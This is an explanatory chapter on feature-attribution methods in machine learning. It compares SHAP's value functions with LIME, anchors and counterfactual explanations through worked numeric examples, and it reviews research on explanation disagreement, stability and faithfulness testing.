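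## Deciding what it means for SHAP to leave a feature out

Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP's value function has to fill in values for the unknown features. The last section often did this by treating an unknown symptom as absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers have used many different rules under the same name, with very different results, so SHAP is a family of methods.

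### Four ways to fill the gap

In the formulas below, *x* is the case being explained, *S* is the set of known features and *f* is the model.

**Fixed baseline.** Unknown features take their values from one reference case *b*:

*v*(*S*) = *f*(*x* for features in *S*, *b* for the rest)

This explains why the case got a different output from the reference case. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender could choose a reference applicant of the same age as the refused one. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

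**Marginal.** Unknown features take their values from each case in the background data in turn, and SHAP averages the outputs:

*v*(*S*) = average of *f*(*x* for features in *S*, background values for the rest)

The background values don't have to fit the known ones. This version describes how the model responds when someone sets some inputs and leaves the others at typical values.

**Conditional.** SHAP averages only over cases that share the known values:

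*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X* matches *x* on *S*]

This is the output that somebody would expect if they knew only those facts about the person.

**Causal.** Someone changes the known features in the real world, and the other features respond:

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X* matches *x* on *S*)]

The "do" marks an intervention, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose that losing a job lowers a person's income, and a credit model uses income but not employment. Marginal SHAP gives employment zero credit because it can only represent direct effects, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes. The causal version gives employment some of the credit. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional", but *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses that word for the causal one.

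The sickness score shows how much the choice matters. Take the 100 training patients from the last section, of whom 40 had neither symptom, 10 had only a fever, 10 had only a cough and 40 had both. A patient with only a fever has a score of 5:

| Value function | Starting value | Fever present | Cough absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (healthy person) | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1.8 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
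| Conditional | 1.8 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

The missing cough explains a good deal when the patient is compared with the average patient, since a cough would have lowered the score, but nothing when the comparison is with a healthy person. The marginal and conditional versions differ because fever and cough tend to occur together. When only the fever is known, the marginal version uses a 50% chance of a cough, which gives an expected score of 3.5. The conditional version uses the 80% rate among patients with a fever, which gives 2.6.

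### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a simpler example. Imagine that a bank has stored the same fact about its customers in two columns. Both columns are 1 for half the customers and 0 for the other half. The model outputs the first column and ignores the second. For a customer with 1 in both columns, the value functions are:

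| Known columns | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ in one row. When only the second column is known, the marginal version still draws the first column from all customers, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional version draws it only from customers with 1 in the second column, who all have 1 in the first column too, so the average output is 1.

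SHAP then averages what each column adds over the two possible orders:

| Order | Marginal: first column | Marginal: second column | Conditional: first column | Conditional: second column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, then second | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Second, then first | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a column that the model never uses.

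The causal answer depends on why the columns are equal. If the second fact causes the first, changing the second changes the output, and the causal version agrees with the conditional one. If the first causes the second, or something else causes both, the causal version agrees with the marginal one. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes keeping the conditional value function but counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the second fact causes the first, this method gives all the credit to the second column, which the model doesn't use.

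### Why Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal one, which gives the same result when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function is the right one to use, and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional one more accurately is a mistake.

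They distinguish a fact about a person from the number entered into the model. The numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them while leaving the rest alone. Entering a different value in the bank's second column would not change the output, so that column's attribution should be zero. This argument doesn't depend on how the facts affect each other in the real world.

With conditional SHAP, a non-zero attribution doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a linear model of diabetes progression, built from data on 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that a model uses a forbidden feature.

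This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the rule applies to the value function and not to the model. When the bank's second column becomes known first, it raises the conditional value function from 0.5 to 1.

### Customers who could not exist

Marginal SHAP shares LIME's problem of impossible samples. In this example, it ran the bank's model on customers with 1 in one column and 0 in the other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) traces the complaint about "impossible data points" to *Asymmetric Shapley values*.

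Including impossible customers did no harm above because the model ignored the second column. But suppose a second model gives the same output for every real customer, and outputs 10 for the impossible combination of 0 in the first column and 1 in the second. When only the second column is known, the marginal value function is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. The first column adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 if it comes second, for an average of −2, so an output that no customer will ever receive has changed its contribution from positive to negative. The second column gets +2.5.

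Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, because it always gives the same values to models that agree on every real case. That suits a customer who wants to understand her own result, but a developer worried about data-entry errors would want to know about the 10.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, object that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to draw unknown features from estimates of their conditional distribution. In a simulation with ten related, skewed features, they measured error as the distance from the exact conditional values. The average error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP, 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 0.199 for the best of the new methods. This shows that marginal SHAP is a poor approximation to conditional SHAP, but not which of them a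 user should want.

Their study of mortgage defaults used a model with 28 features of customers' balances and transactions, which the researchers sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, one group raised the risk of default more than any other according to the new method, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP.

Conditional SHAP is also hard to estimate. If none of an applicant's exact values occurs elsewhere in the data, any one of those values identifies her. The first feature to become known then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this result by adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data. Counting similar cases as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar they have to be.

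### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They describe marginal SHAP as "true to the model" and conditional SHAP as "true to the data", and they tested each on a task they expected to suit it.

The first task used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, then set them to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed. On the log-odds scale the model is linear, and for a linear model the marginal attribution is

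weight × (applicant's value − average value)

which is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, which is often false.

The second task was to find the genes behind a drug response. The researchers took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit across each group and found more of the 40 genes. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours. A scientist may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

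Chen and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues, also in 2020, considered the existence of two versions an irreconcilable problem for Shapley-based attribution. Chen and colleagues' reply works for a user who knows which question she is asking. It is less helpful to a refused applicant who wants credit to go only to features the model uses and also wants no comparison with impossible people, because neither version can guarantee both when features are correlated.

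### Which properties each version keeps

The theorem behind SHAP guarantees certain properties of the value function, and Sundararajan and Najmi asked which of them carry over to the model. One that they examined is monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it should not lower its attribution. They tested it on the model 100*x* + *y*, with three equally likely cases:

| *x* | *y* | Output | Conditional attribution of *y* |
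|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | +16.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | −7.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |

Raising *y* from 0 to 1 raises the output, but the attribution of *y* falls from positive to negative. This is because *y* = 0 occurs only with *x* = 1, so learning that *y* is 0 also reveals that *x* is 1, which raises the expected output. A reader who compared the two explanations might conclude that raising *y* lowers the output.

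Fixed-baseline SHAP avoids this failure. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that it is the only method with a particular set of properties, including monotonicity and zero attribution for unused features. The user still has to choose the baseline, and there may be no obvious candidate. Marginal SHAP keeps these two properties because it averages over many baselines.

Marginal SHAP can violate symmetry. If a model adds two features and both equal 2, marginal SHAP gives them different attributions when their averages differ. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable, since the value further from its average does more to explain an unusual output. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead rewrites the properties to cover the model and the data together. In its version, a feature is guaranteed an attribution of zero only if it makes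 no difference to either.

### Using causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that data alone can't prevent some misleading attributions. Imagine that a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both the disease and the carbohydrates in the breakfast raise her blood glucose:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

In one simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes. A glucose reading of 140 means a risk of over 99% if the patient's carbohydrate intake at breakfast was 10, but under 1% if it was 110, because the large breakfast explains the reading. Conditional SHAP therefore counts carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. Someone could easily take this to mean that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

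Their method, cc-Shapley, explains the disease instead of a model's output. When it measures what one feature adds, it treats the other features as if someone had intervened to set their values. Setting a patient's glucose to 140 would reveal nothing about what she ate or whether she is ill, so carbohydrates get zero credit. Glucose still gets credit, including the extra amount it gets when we know what she ate for breakfast.

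The method requires a correct diagram of what causes what, and two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. Its attributions generally don't add up to the prediction. It is also suited to a scientist studying what is related to diabetes, rather than a developer checking how a model works. A good diabetes model should use the breakfast to interpret the glucose reading, so an explanation of that model would be wrong to give carbohydrates an attribution of zero. Martin and Haufe report that the method from *Causal Shapley Values* still gives carbohydrates a negative role here, but that method is meant to explain the model, whose output does fall as carbohydrates rise.

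### When an irrelevant feature scores higher

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, make an objection that applies even when features are independent. One of their examples has two features and four equally likely cases:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

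Take the last case. Because the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is. The researchers call a feature relevant if it belongs to a smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction, so only the first feature is relevant here. SHAP starts from the average output of 0.75. The expected output is 1 when only the first feature is known and 1.25 when only the second is:

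- First feature: ½ × [(1 − 0.75) + (1 − 1.25)] = 0
- Second feature: ½ × [(1.25 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The relevant feature gets zero and the irrelevant one gets all the credit. The marginal and conditional versions give the same result here, so choosing between them doesn't help. In another of their examples, with three features, the only relevant feature again gets zero, while the two irrelevant ones get 0.08 and −0.5.

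The researchers propose keeping Shapley's formula and replacing the value function with one based on logic. The simplest such function equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. With this function, the formula gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

A defender of SHAP can answer that it isn't meant to measure relevance in this sense. It explains why the output is 0.25 above average, and the second feature does raise the expected output when it becomes known first. The first feature's score of zero is the sum of a main effect of +0.25 and an interaction share of −0.25, which a chart with interactions would show separately. The logical version also loses information, since its scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. If the output is a number, using the logical version also means deciding how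 much the output can change and still count as the same prediction.

This justifies the calculation but not its common use. Many readers treat a SHAP chart as a ranking of what mattered, and in these examples the ranking is wrong about which feature could have changed the result. The examples are artificial, so they don't show how often this happens with real models.

### What the software does and what to report

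KernelSHAP uses the marginal version, and so do recent releases of TreeSHAP by default, as Gnasso reports in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The shapr package, which grew out of the work by Aas and colleagues, estimates conditional values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Gnasso considers the choice unsettled and says the two versions measure different things.

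"We used SHAP" is therefore not enough information to interpret or repeat an analysis. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that researchers should publish the assumptions behind attributions along with the results. A lender might write: "These are marginal SHAP values for the log-odds of default, calculated with [software name and version]. The background data are 500 randomly chosen applicants whom we approved last year." The background data matter because comparing an applicant with approved applicants can give different reasons than comparing them with all applicants. Analysts who report conditional values should also say how they estimated the missing features, and those who report causal values should include the causal diagram.

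The report should also point out strongly correlated features. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the attributions within each correlated group. For the bank's two identical columns, the total is 0.5 under both versions of SHAP, so the disagreement disappears. Grouping doesn't always resolve the disagreement, and in the mortgage study the two versions still contradicted each other about whole groups. An analyst should compute both versions when it is feasible. In the mortgage data, they largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the rest and differed widely on two that were not, so a large difference suggests that an attribution depends on how SHAP filled in the features it left out.

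## Choosing between LIME and SHAP when they disagree

For the patient with a fever and a cough, LIME gave each symptom −1.4 when it gave more weight to versions closer to her, and SHAP gave each symptom +1. Both calculations are correct. LIME estimates how the score responds to small changes to her symptoms, while SHAP divides the difference between her score of 2 and a healthy person's score of 0 across the two symptoms.

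### Why the signs differ

Both methods fit a linear surrogate to the same four versions of the patient. They differ only in how much each version counts:

| Version | Model | LIME's surrogate | SHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 2 | 2.53 | 2 |
| One symptom | 5 | 3.93 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 5.33 | 0 |

In the LIME calculation, the version with neither symptom had a tenth of the patient's own weight, so the surrogate could fit the versions with one symptom more closely while missing that version badly. The versions with one symptom score higher than the patient, so LIME's slope is negative. SHAP's surrogate has to match the patient and the healthy person exactly, so its slope is positive, but it misses the versions with one symptom by 4.

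Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that many conflicts have this form. Eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear model to the black box around one case. They differ in how they measure error and in the neighbourhood they use, meaning which altered versions of the case they include and how much weight each gets. The researchers also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any linear surrogate can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its worst error is at least *d*. For the sickness score, *d* is 2 points, and the two surrogates in the table have worst errors of 5.33 and 4. Neither method can be best everywhere, so a user has to decide which neighbourhood matters.

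The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues explained 100 life-expectancy predictions from a neural network, then altered the features that each method had ranked as unimportant. Two gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs, did worse than LIME and KernelSHAP when the researchers set these features to zero, but better when they added random noise.

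They advise preferring methods that would recover the weights of a linear black-box model. In their set-up, LIME and KernelSHAP don't do this for continuous features, because both return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. That is a defect only for someone who wants to know the slope rather than how much the feature contributed.

### The two methods on the same terms

| | LIME | SHAP |
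|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the output vary among altered versions near this case? | How much does each feature contribute to the difference between this output and a reference output? |
| Units | Change in output when a part is present, or a slope if binning is off | Those of the output, such as probability or log-odds |
| Sum of attributions | No fixed total | Prediction minus base value |
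| Randomness | New altered versions in each run | KernelSHAP samples combinations when there are many features; TreeSHAP needs no sampling |
| Cost | One model evaluation per altered version | KernelSHAP: one per combination and background case; TreeSHAP: fast, but only for trees |
| Main settings | Kernel width, parts or bins, length of explanation, number of samples | Value function, background data, output scale, number of samples |
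| Interactions | Mixed into the coefficients, depending on the weights | Shared equally among the features involved, unless reported separately |

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that LIME's explanations are hard to check for completeness because their attributions don't have to add up to a fixed total. SHAP's attributions do, but this is only a limited check, because they can add up correctly and still divide the credit badly among the features.

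Whether LIME or SHAP needs more compute depends on the SHAP variant and the settings. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as needing more compute than TreeSHAP. But KernelSHAP with 1,500 feature combinations and 40 background cases evaluates the model 60,000 times, compared with 5,000 for LIME with its default setting for tabular data.

The evidence on stability is also mixed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* found SHAP more stable than LIME in its experiment. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both methods unstable on a neural network trained on census data. LIME had a robustness score of 17.8 and SHAP 13.5, compared with 85.0 for DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internals. Both results may be right, since stability depends on the model, the version of SHAP and whether researchers test it by repeating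 the calculation or by altering the case.

Some apparent conflicts come only from the units. With binning off, LIME might estimate that each extra year of age raises an applicant's predicted risk by 0.004, which is a slope. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) convert such slopes into contributions before comparing them with SHAP. They multiply each slope by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which is also how marginal SHAP calculates contributions for a linear model.

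If the average age is 40, the SHAP contribution for a 30-year-old is 0.004 × (−10) = −0.04. An analyst who compared LIME's coefficient of +0.004 with SHAP's contribution of −0.04 would wrongly report a conflict.

Selbæk and Hammer also tried to rebuild models' predictions from their explanations. SHAP did best on real datasets with related features. When features were independent, it did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one feature varies.

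### How often explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said that methods disagreed when they gave different top features, ranked the top features differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

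The researchers turned these views into six measures. Suppose LIME's top three features for a loan application are, in order, income (+), missed payments (−) and age (+), and SHAP's are income (+), age (−) and missed payments (−).

| Measure | What it counts | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 |
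| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity in the order of chosen features, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2/3 |

An analyst who reports only feature agreement would call this a perfect match, even though the methods disagree about whether age helped the applicant.

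Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but both used the same predefined object outlines as patches. The defendants' records had only seven features, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Using more samples would not have resolved these disagreements, because the explanations had already stopped changing.

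They then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions about defendants. When a conflict involved KernelSHAP, people chose it 66.7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third concerned intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring a property such as faithfulness.

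Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is especially risky because it discards the surprising results that can reveal a fault. Doctors who chose whichever explanation showed asthma raising the risk of death would have missed the fault in the pneumonia model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right when the model was trained to produce it.

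Even without such training, LIME and SHAP can agree and both mislead. Amoukou and Brunel show that SHAP, like LIME, can credit features that play no part in a prediction. Suppose a model approves applicants under 60 if their income is high, and older applicants if their savings are high. Half of all applicants are 60 or over, half have a high income and half have high savings, all independently. For a 65-year-old with a high income and high savings, the model outputs 1 (approval) whatever her income is. SHAP still gives income +0.125, along with +0.375 for savings and 0 for age, because it averages over every order in which the features could be revealed, and in some of them her income comes before her age. LIME with a very wide kernel gives income and savings +0.5 each. With a very narrow kernel, it gives income almost nothing, which is the better answer for an applicant who wants to know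 whether her income mattered.

### A test on 120 census records

A change in an explanation means little unless it is larger than the change from rerunning the same method. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared LIME and KernelSHAP on this basis. Patel used both to explain a random forest's predictions of whether 120 people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then grouped ages into three, five or ten bins and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their bin. The bins had either equal widths or equal numbers of people, which gave six conditions. With three bins of equal width, for example, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41.

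| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which age's attribution shifted more than in a rerun | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Size of the shift, compared with a rerun | 2.4 to 59 times | 0.06 to 3.2 times |
| Rank correlation between two runs on unchanged data | 0.997 | 0.944 |

LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs. Binning, a routine step in preparing the data, changed the sizes of SHAP's attributions but hardly changed the feature rankings. The median rank correlation before and after binning was never below 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same, so someone who read only those would rarely have noticed a change. Checking the predictions would not have revealed it either, since at most 5.8% of people moved to a different predicted class.

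These results don't show that LIME is more robust. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, so they change whenever that difference does. LIME's surrogate has an intercept that can absorb such a change. LIME also fits a straight line across the steps that binning creates, which may smooth them away, and its noise may hide real shifts. The changes in SHAP's attributions may even be faithful. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, binning is equivalent to explaining the original model after rounding the ages of both the person and the background cases.

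The experiment covers one dataset, one model and one feature. KernelSHAP used 60,000 model evaluations per explanation and LIME used 5,000, so LIME would be less noisy with more samples. Patel also turned off LIME's own binning to keep it from interfering, so the default version might behave differently. The comparisons before and after binning reused the same random draws, while the reruns used new ones, so if binning shifts LIME's result by less than a rerun does, the shift is small but may still be real.

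### When equally accurate models disagree

A lender can also get conflicting explanations from the same method after retraining its model or switching to an equally accurate one. Choosing between LIME and SHAP doesn't resolve this conflict, because the models themselves may differ.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data with different random seeds and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. Two features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models, which is close to random. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. Rankings become unstable when features are both strongly correlated and similarly important. The researchers found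 unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Part of this instability came from the test data, which also changed with each seed. Fixing the test set for the breast cancer models reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. Noise in SHAP itself mattered much less than retraining. Recalculating KernelSHAP for one neural network with new background data made 11% of pairs unstable, compared with 87% after retraining.

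Caraker and colleagues proved that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no method can match each model, give the same ranking after every retraining and always put one feature above the other. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties. Even then, the order of the perimeter and area measurements flipped 30% of the time. Averaging also doesn't show a refused applicant how the specific model that refused her works, because it describes the whole group of models.

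Switching to a different type of model can change explanations even when the predictions stay the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings for cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. For defendants classified as high-risk by both XGBoost and logistic regression, the main factor was prior convictions in the first model and age in the second.

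Some of that gap may come from the explanation methods, because the study used TreeSHAP for trees and KernelSHAP for the linear model. The study also reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different seeds. But Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost ignores the seed unless the user turns on random sampling, so the study may have compared identical models.

*CASHomon Sets* (2026) also reports that the choice of model type can substantially change which features equally good models rely on most. In a study of heart attacks, *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) found both LIME and SHAP highly sensitive to the model and to correlated features. However, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that different attributions do not prove that two models work differently.

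This variety allows "x-hacking", which means choosing the accurate model with the most convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that automatically train and select models, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. The important features were mostly the same across AutoGluon's best models but varied much more across H2O's, which gave H2O users more opportunity for x-hacking. The study measured features' overall importance, so it doesn't show how often explanations of single predictions would conflict.

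### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

Attributions don't answer some questions. Suppose a clinic immediately sees anyone with a sickness score of at least 4. The patient with both symptoms scores 2, so she has to wait.

An anchor is a rule for which nearly all matching cases get the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, introduced anchors in 2018. A rule's precision is the share of matching cases that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all cases that match. The method searches for a rule that reaches a chosen precision, such as 95%, with as much coverage as possible.

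Of the 100 training patients from earlier, 50 had a fever. Forty of those also had a cough and have to wait, so "has a fever" has only 80% precision. "Has a fever and a cough" has 100% precision and 40% coverage, so it qualifies as an anchor. A nurse could apply it to other patients, which she can't do with a list of attributions. But precision depends on how the user draws the cases. If the two symptoms were independent and equally common, the precision of "has a fever" would fall to 50%.

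A common way to find a counterfactual explanation is to look for the smallest change to the case that would lead to a different decision:

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = the desired decision

Here *x* is the original case and *x*′ is the changed one. For this patient, one counterfactual is "without the cough, you would be seen immediately" and another is "without the fever, you would be seen immediately". Someone has to decide which to give her. Counterfactuals are useful to people who want a different decision next time, and they also come up in debates about legal rights to an explanation. They apply only to the model that produced them. Thackshanaramana B points out that a different model with the same predictions may require different changes from the same person.

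### Choosing a method and reporting a conflict

| What the user wants to know | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Why is this output higher or lower than a reference? | SHAP, with the reference stated |
| How does the model respond to small changes in this case? | LIME with a narrow kernel, or direct tests of the changes |
| Which facts are enough to produce this decision? | Anchor |
| What would have led to a different decision? | Counterfactual explanation |

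1. Choose the method and its settings before looking at any explanations. This makes it harder to pick the most convenient one.
2. If two methods seem to conflict, compare them on the same output scale, with the same features, and convert slopes into contributions.
3. Run each method at least five times with new random samples. If LIME's attribution for age varies between −0.02 and +0.03, it doesn't clearly conflict with +0.01 from SHAP.
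4. Change the disputed feature, run the model again and see what happens. If changing it alone makes no difference, try changing it together with related features.
5. If the explanation will support a claim about the world or about models in general, retrain the model several times. Report features that keep changing places as a group of interchangeable contributors.
6. If the conflict remains, report both results with their settings and say which question each one answers.

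For the sickness score, a note to the doctor might read: "This patient scores 2, compared with 0 for a healthy person, and her fever and cough contribute equally to the difference (SHAP: +1 each). Removing either symptom alone would raise her score to 5. LIME therefore gives each symptom a negative attribution (−1.4) when it focuses on similar patients."

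## Checking what an explanation tells you about the model

A lender can calculate an explanation correctly, report all its settings and still draw a false conclusion from it. Several checks reduce this risk, and each supports only a limited conclusion:

| Check | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Random sampling did not produce these reasons |
| Measure the surrogate's fit | The coefficients summarise the outputs for the sampled versions of the case |
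| Remove or restore the top-ranked features | The output depends on these features, given the values that replaced them |
| Randomise the model | The explanation depends on what the model learned |
| Plant a known fault | The method can find faults of that kind in similar models |
| Query the model directly | The model gives these outputs for exactly these inputs |

Repeating the run tests an explanation's stability, or how little it changes when someone recomputes it or slightly alters the case. Most of the other checks test how faithful the explanation is to the model.

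### Repeat the run and measure the fit

After rerunning the explanation on the same case, the lender can explain some nearly identical cases. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) did this with records of food security in Madagascar in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They added a little random noise to each of 30 records ten times and scored how much the explanations changed, with 1 meaning no change.

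| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The highest stability score is partly misleading. XGBoost was almost certain of some predictions, and for these TreeSHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero, which can make the explanations look very stable. An unstable explanation may still be faithful, because a small change in the input can move a case across a split in a decision tree and change the model's behaviour. It therefore helps to record the predictions along with the explanations. The dataset had only 253 records, so the exact scores may not carry over to other data.

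For LIME, the next figure to check is R², which was low for both surrogates of the sickness score. Even a high R² shows only that the surrogate fits the model well across the versions LIME sampled, so with a wide kernel the fit may still be poor for the applicant's closest neighbours.

### Remove the top-ranked features

A deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

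Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.90 chance of repaying a loan. Replacing her income with the average lowers this by 0.40, replacing her savings lowers it by 0.15, and replacing her age lowers it by 0.05. One explanation ranks the features in that order and another ranks them in reverse:

| Features replaced | Income, savings, age | Age, savings, income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
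| One | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Three | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average height of the curve | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The average height is the area under the curve divided by the number of steps. A random order would give 0.60 on average, so the ranking that starts with income passes and the reverse ranking fails. In the insertion test, where a higher value is better, the two averages swap. Insertion adds no information here because the features' effects add up, but the two tests can disagree when features interact.

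Both tests depend only on the order of the features. LIME gave each symptom in the sickness example −1.4 and SHAP gave each +1, so both methods rank the symptoms equally. Deleting the symptoms one after the other takes the score from 2 to 5 and then to 0 under either explanation, so the result doesn't show which sign to believe.

A more serious problem is that the replacement values can create unrealistic cases, as LIME and marginal SHAP do. If the lender sets a high earner's income to the average but leaves her large tax bill alone, the output may fall because the combination is strange, even if income had little to do with the original prediction. Similarly, a black patch on a photograph adds sharp edges that the network may react to. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) notes that deletion and insertion results often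 depend on whether the replacement is blurring or a constant colour, and uses blurring to reduce such artefacts. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) instead deletes the features from the training data as well and trains a new model. This makes the inputs familiar, but the new model may rely on different features from the one that made the decision.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, made smaller changes, shifting one feature at a time by a fixed amount. They used models that predicted Californian house prices or the quality of red wines, and compared the effects of the shifts with the attributions.

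| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature failed to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attributions and effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of the top two attributions did not match the ratio of their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions would have a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods did better than chance. But claiming that income mattered more than age is safer than claiming that it mattered twice as much. A low attribution also didn't reliably mean that a feature was irrelevant. Depending on the dataset and method, shifting 26% to 33% of the low-ranked features noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation.

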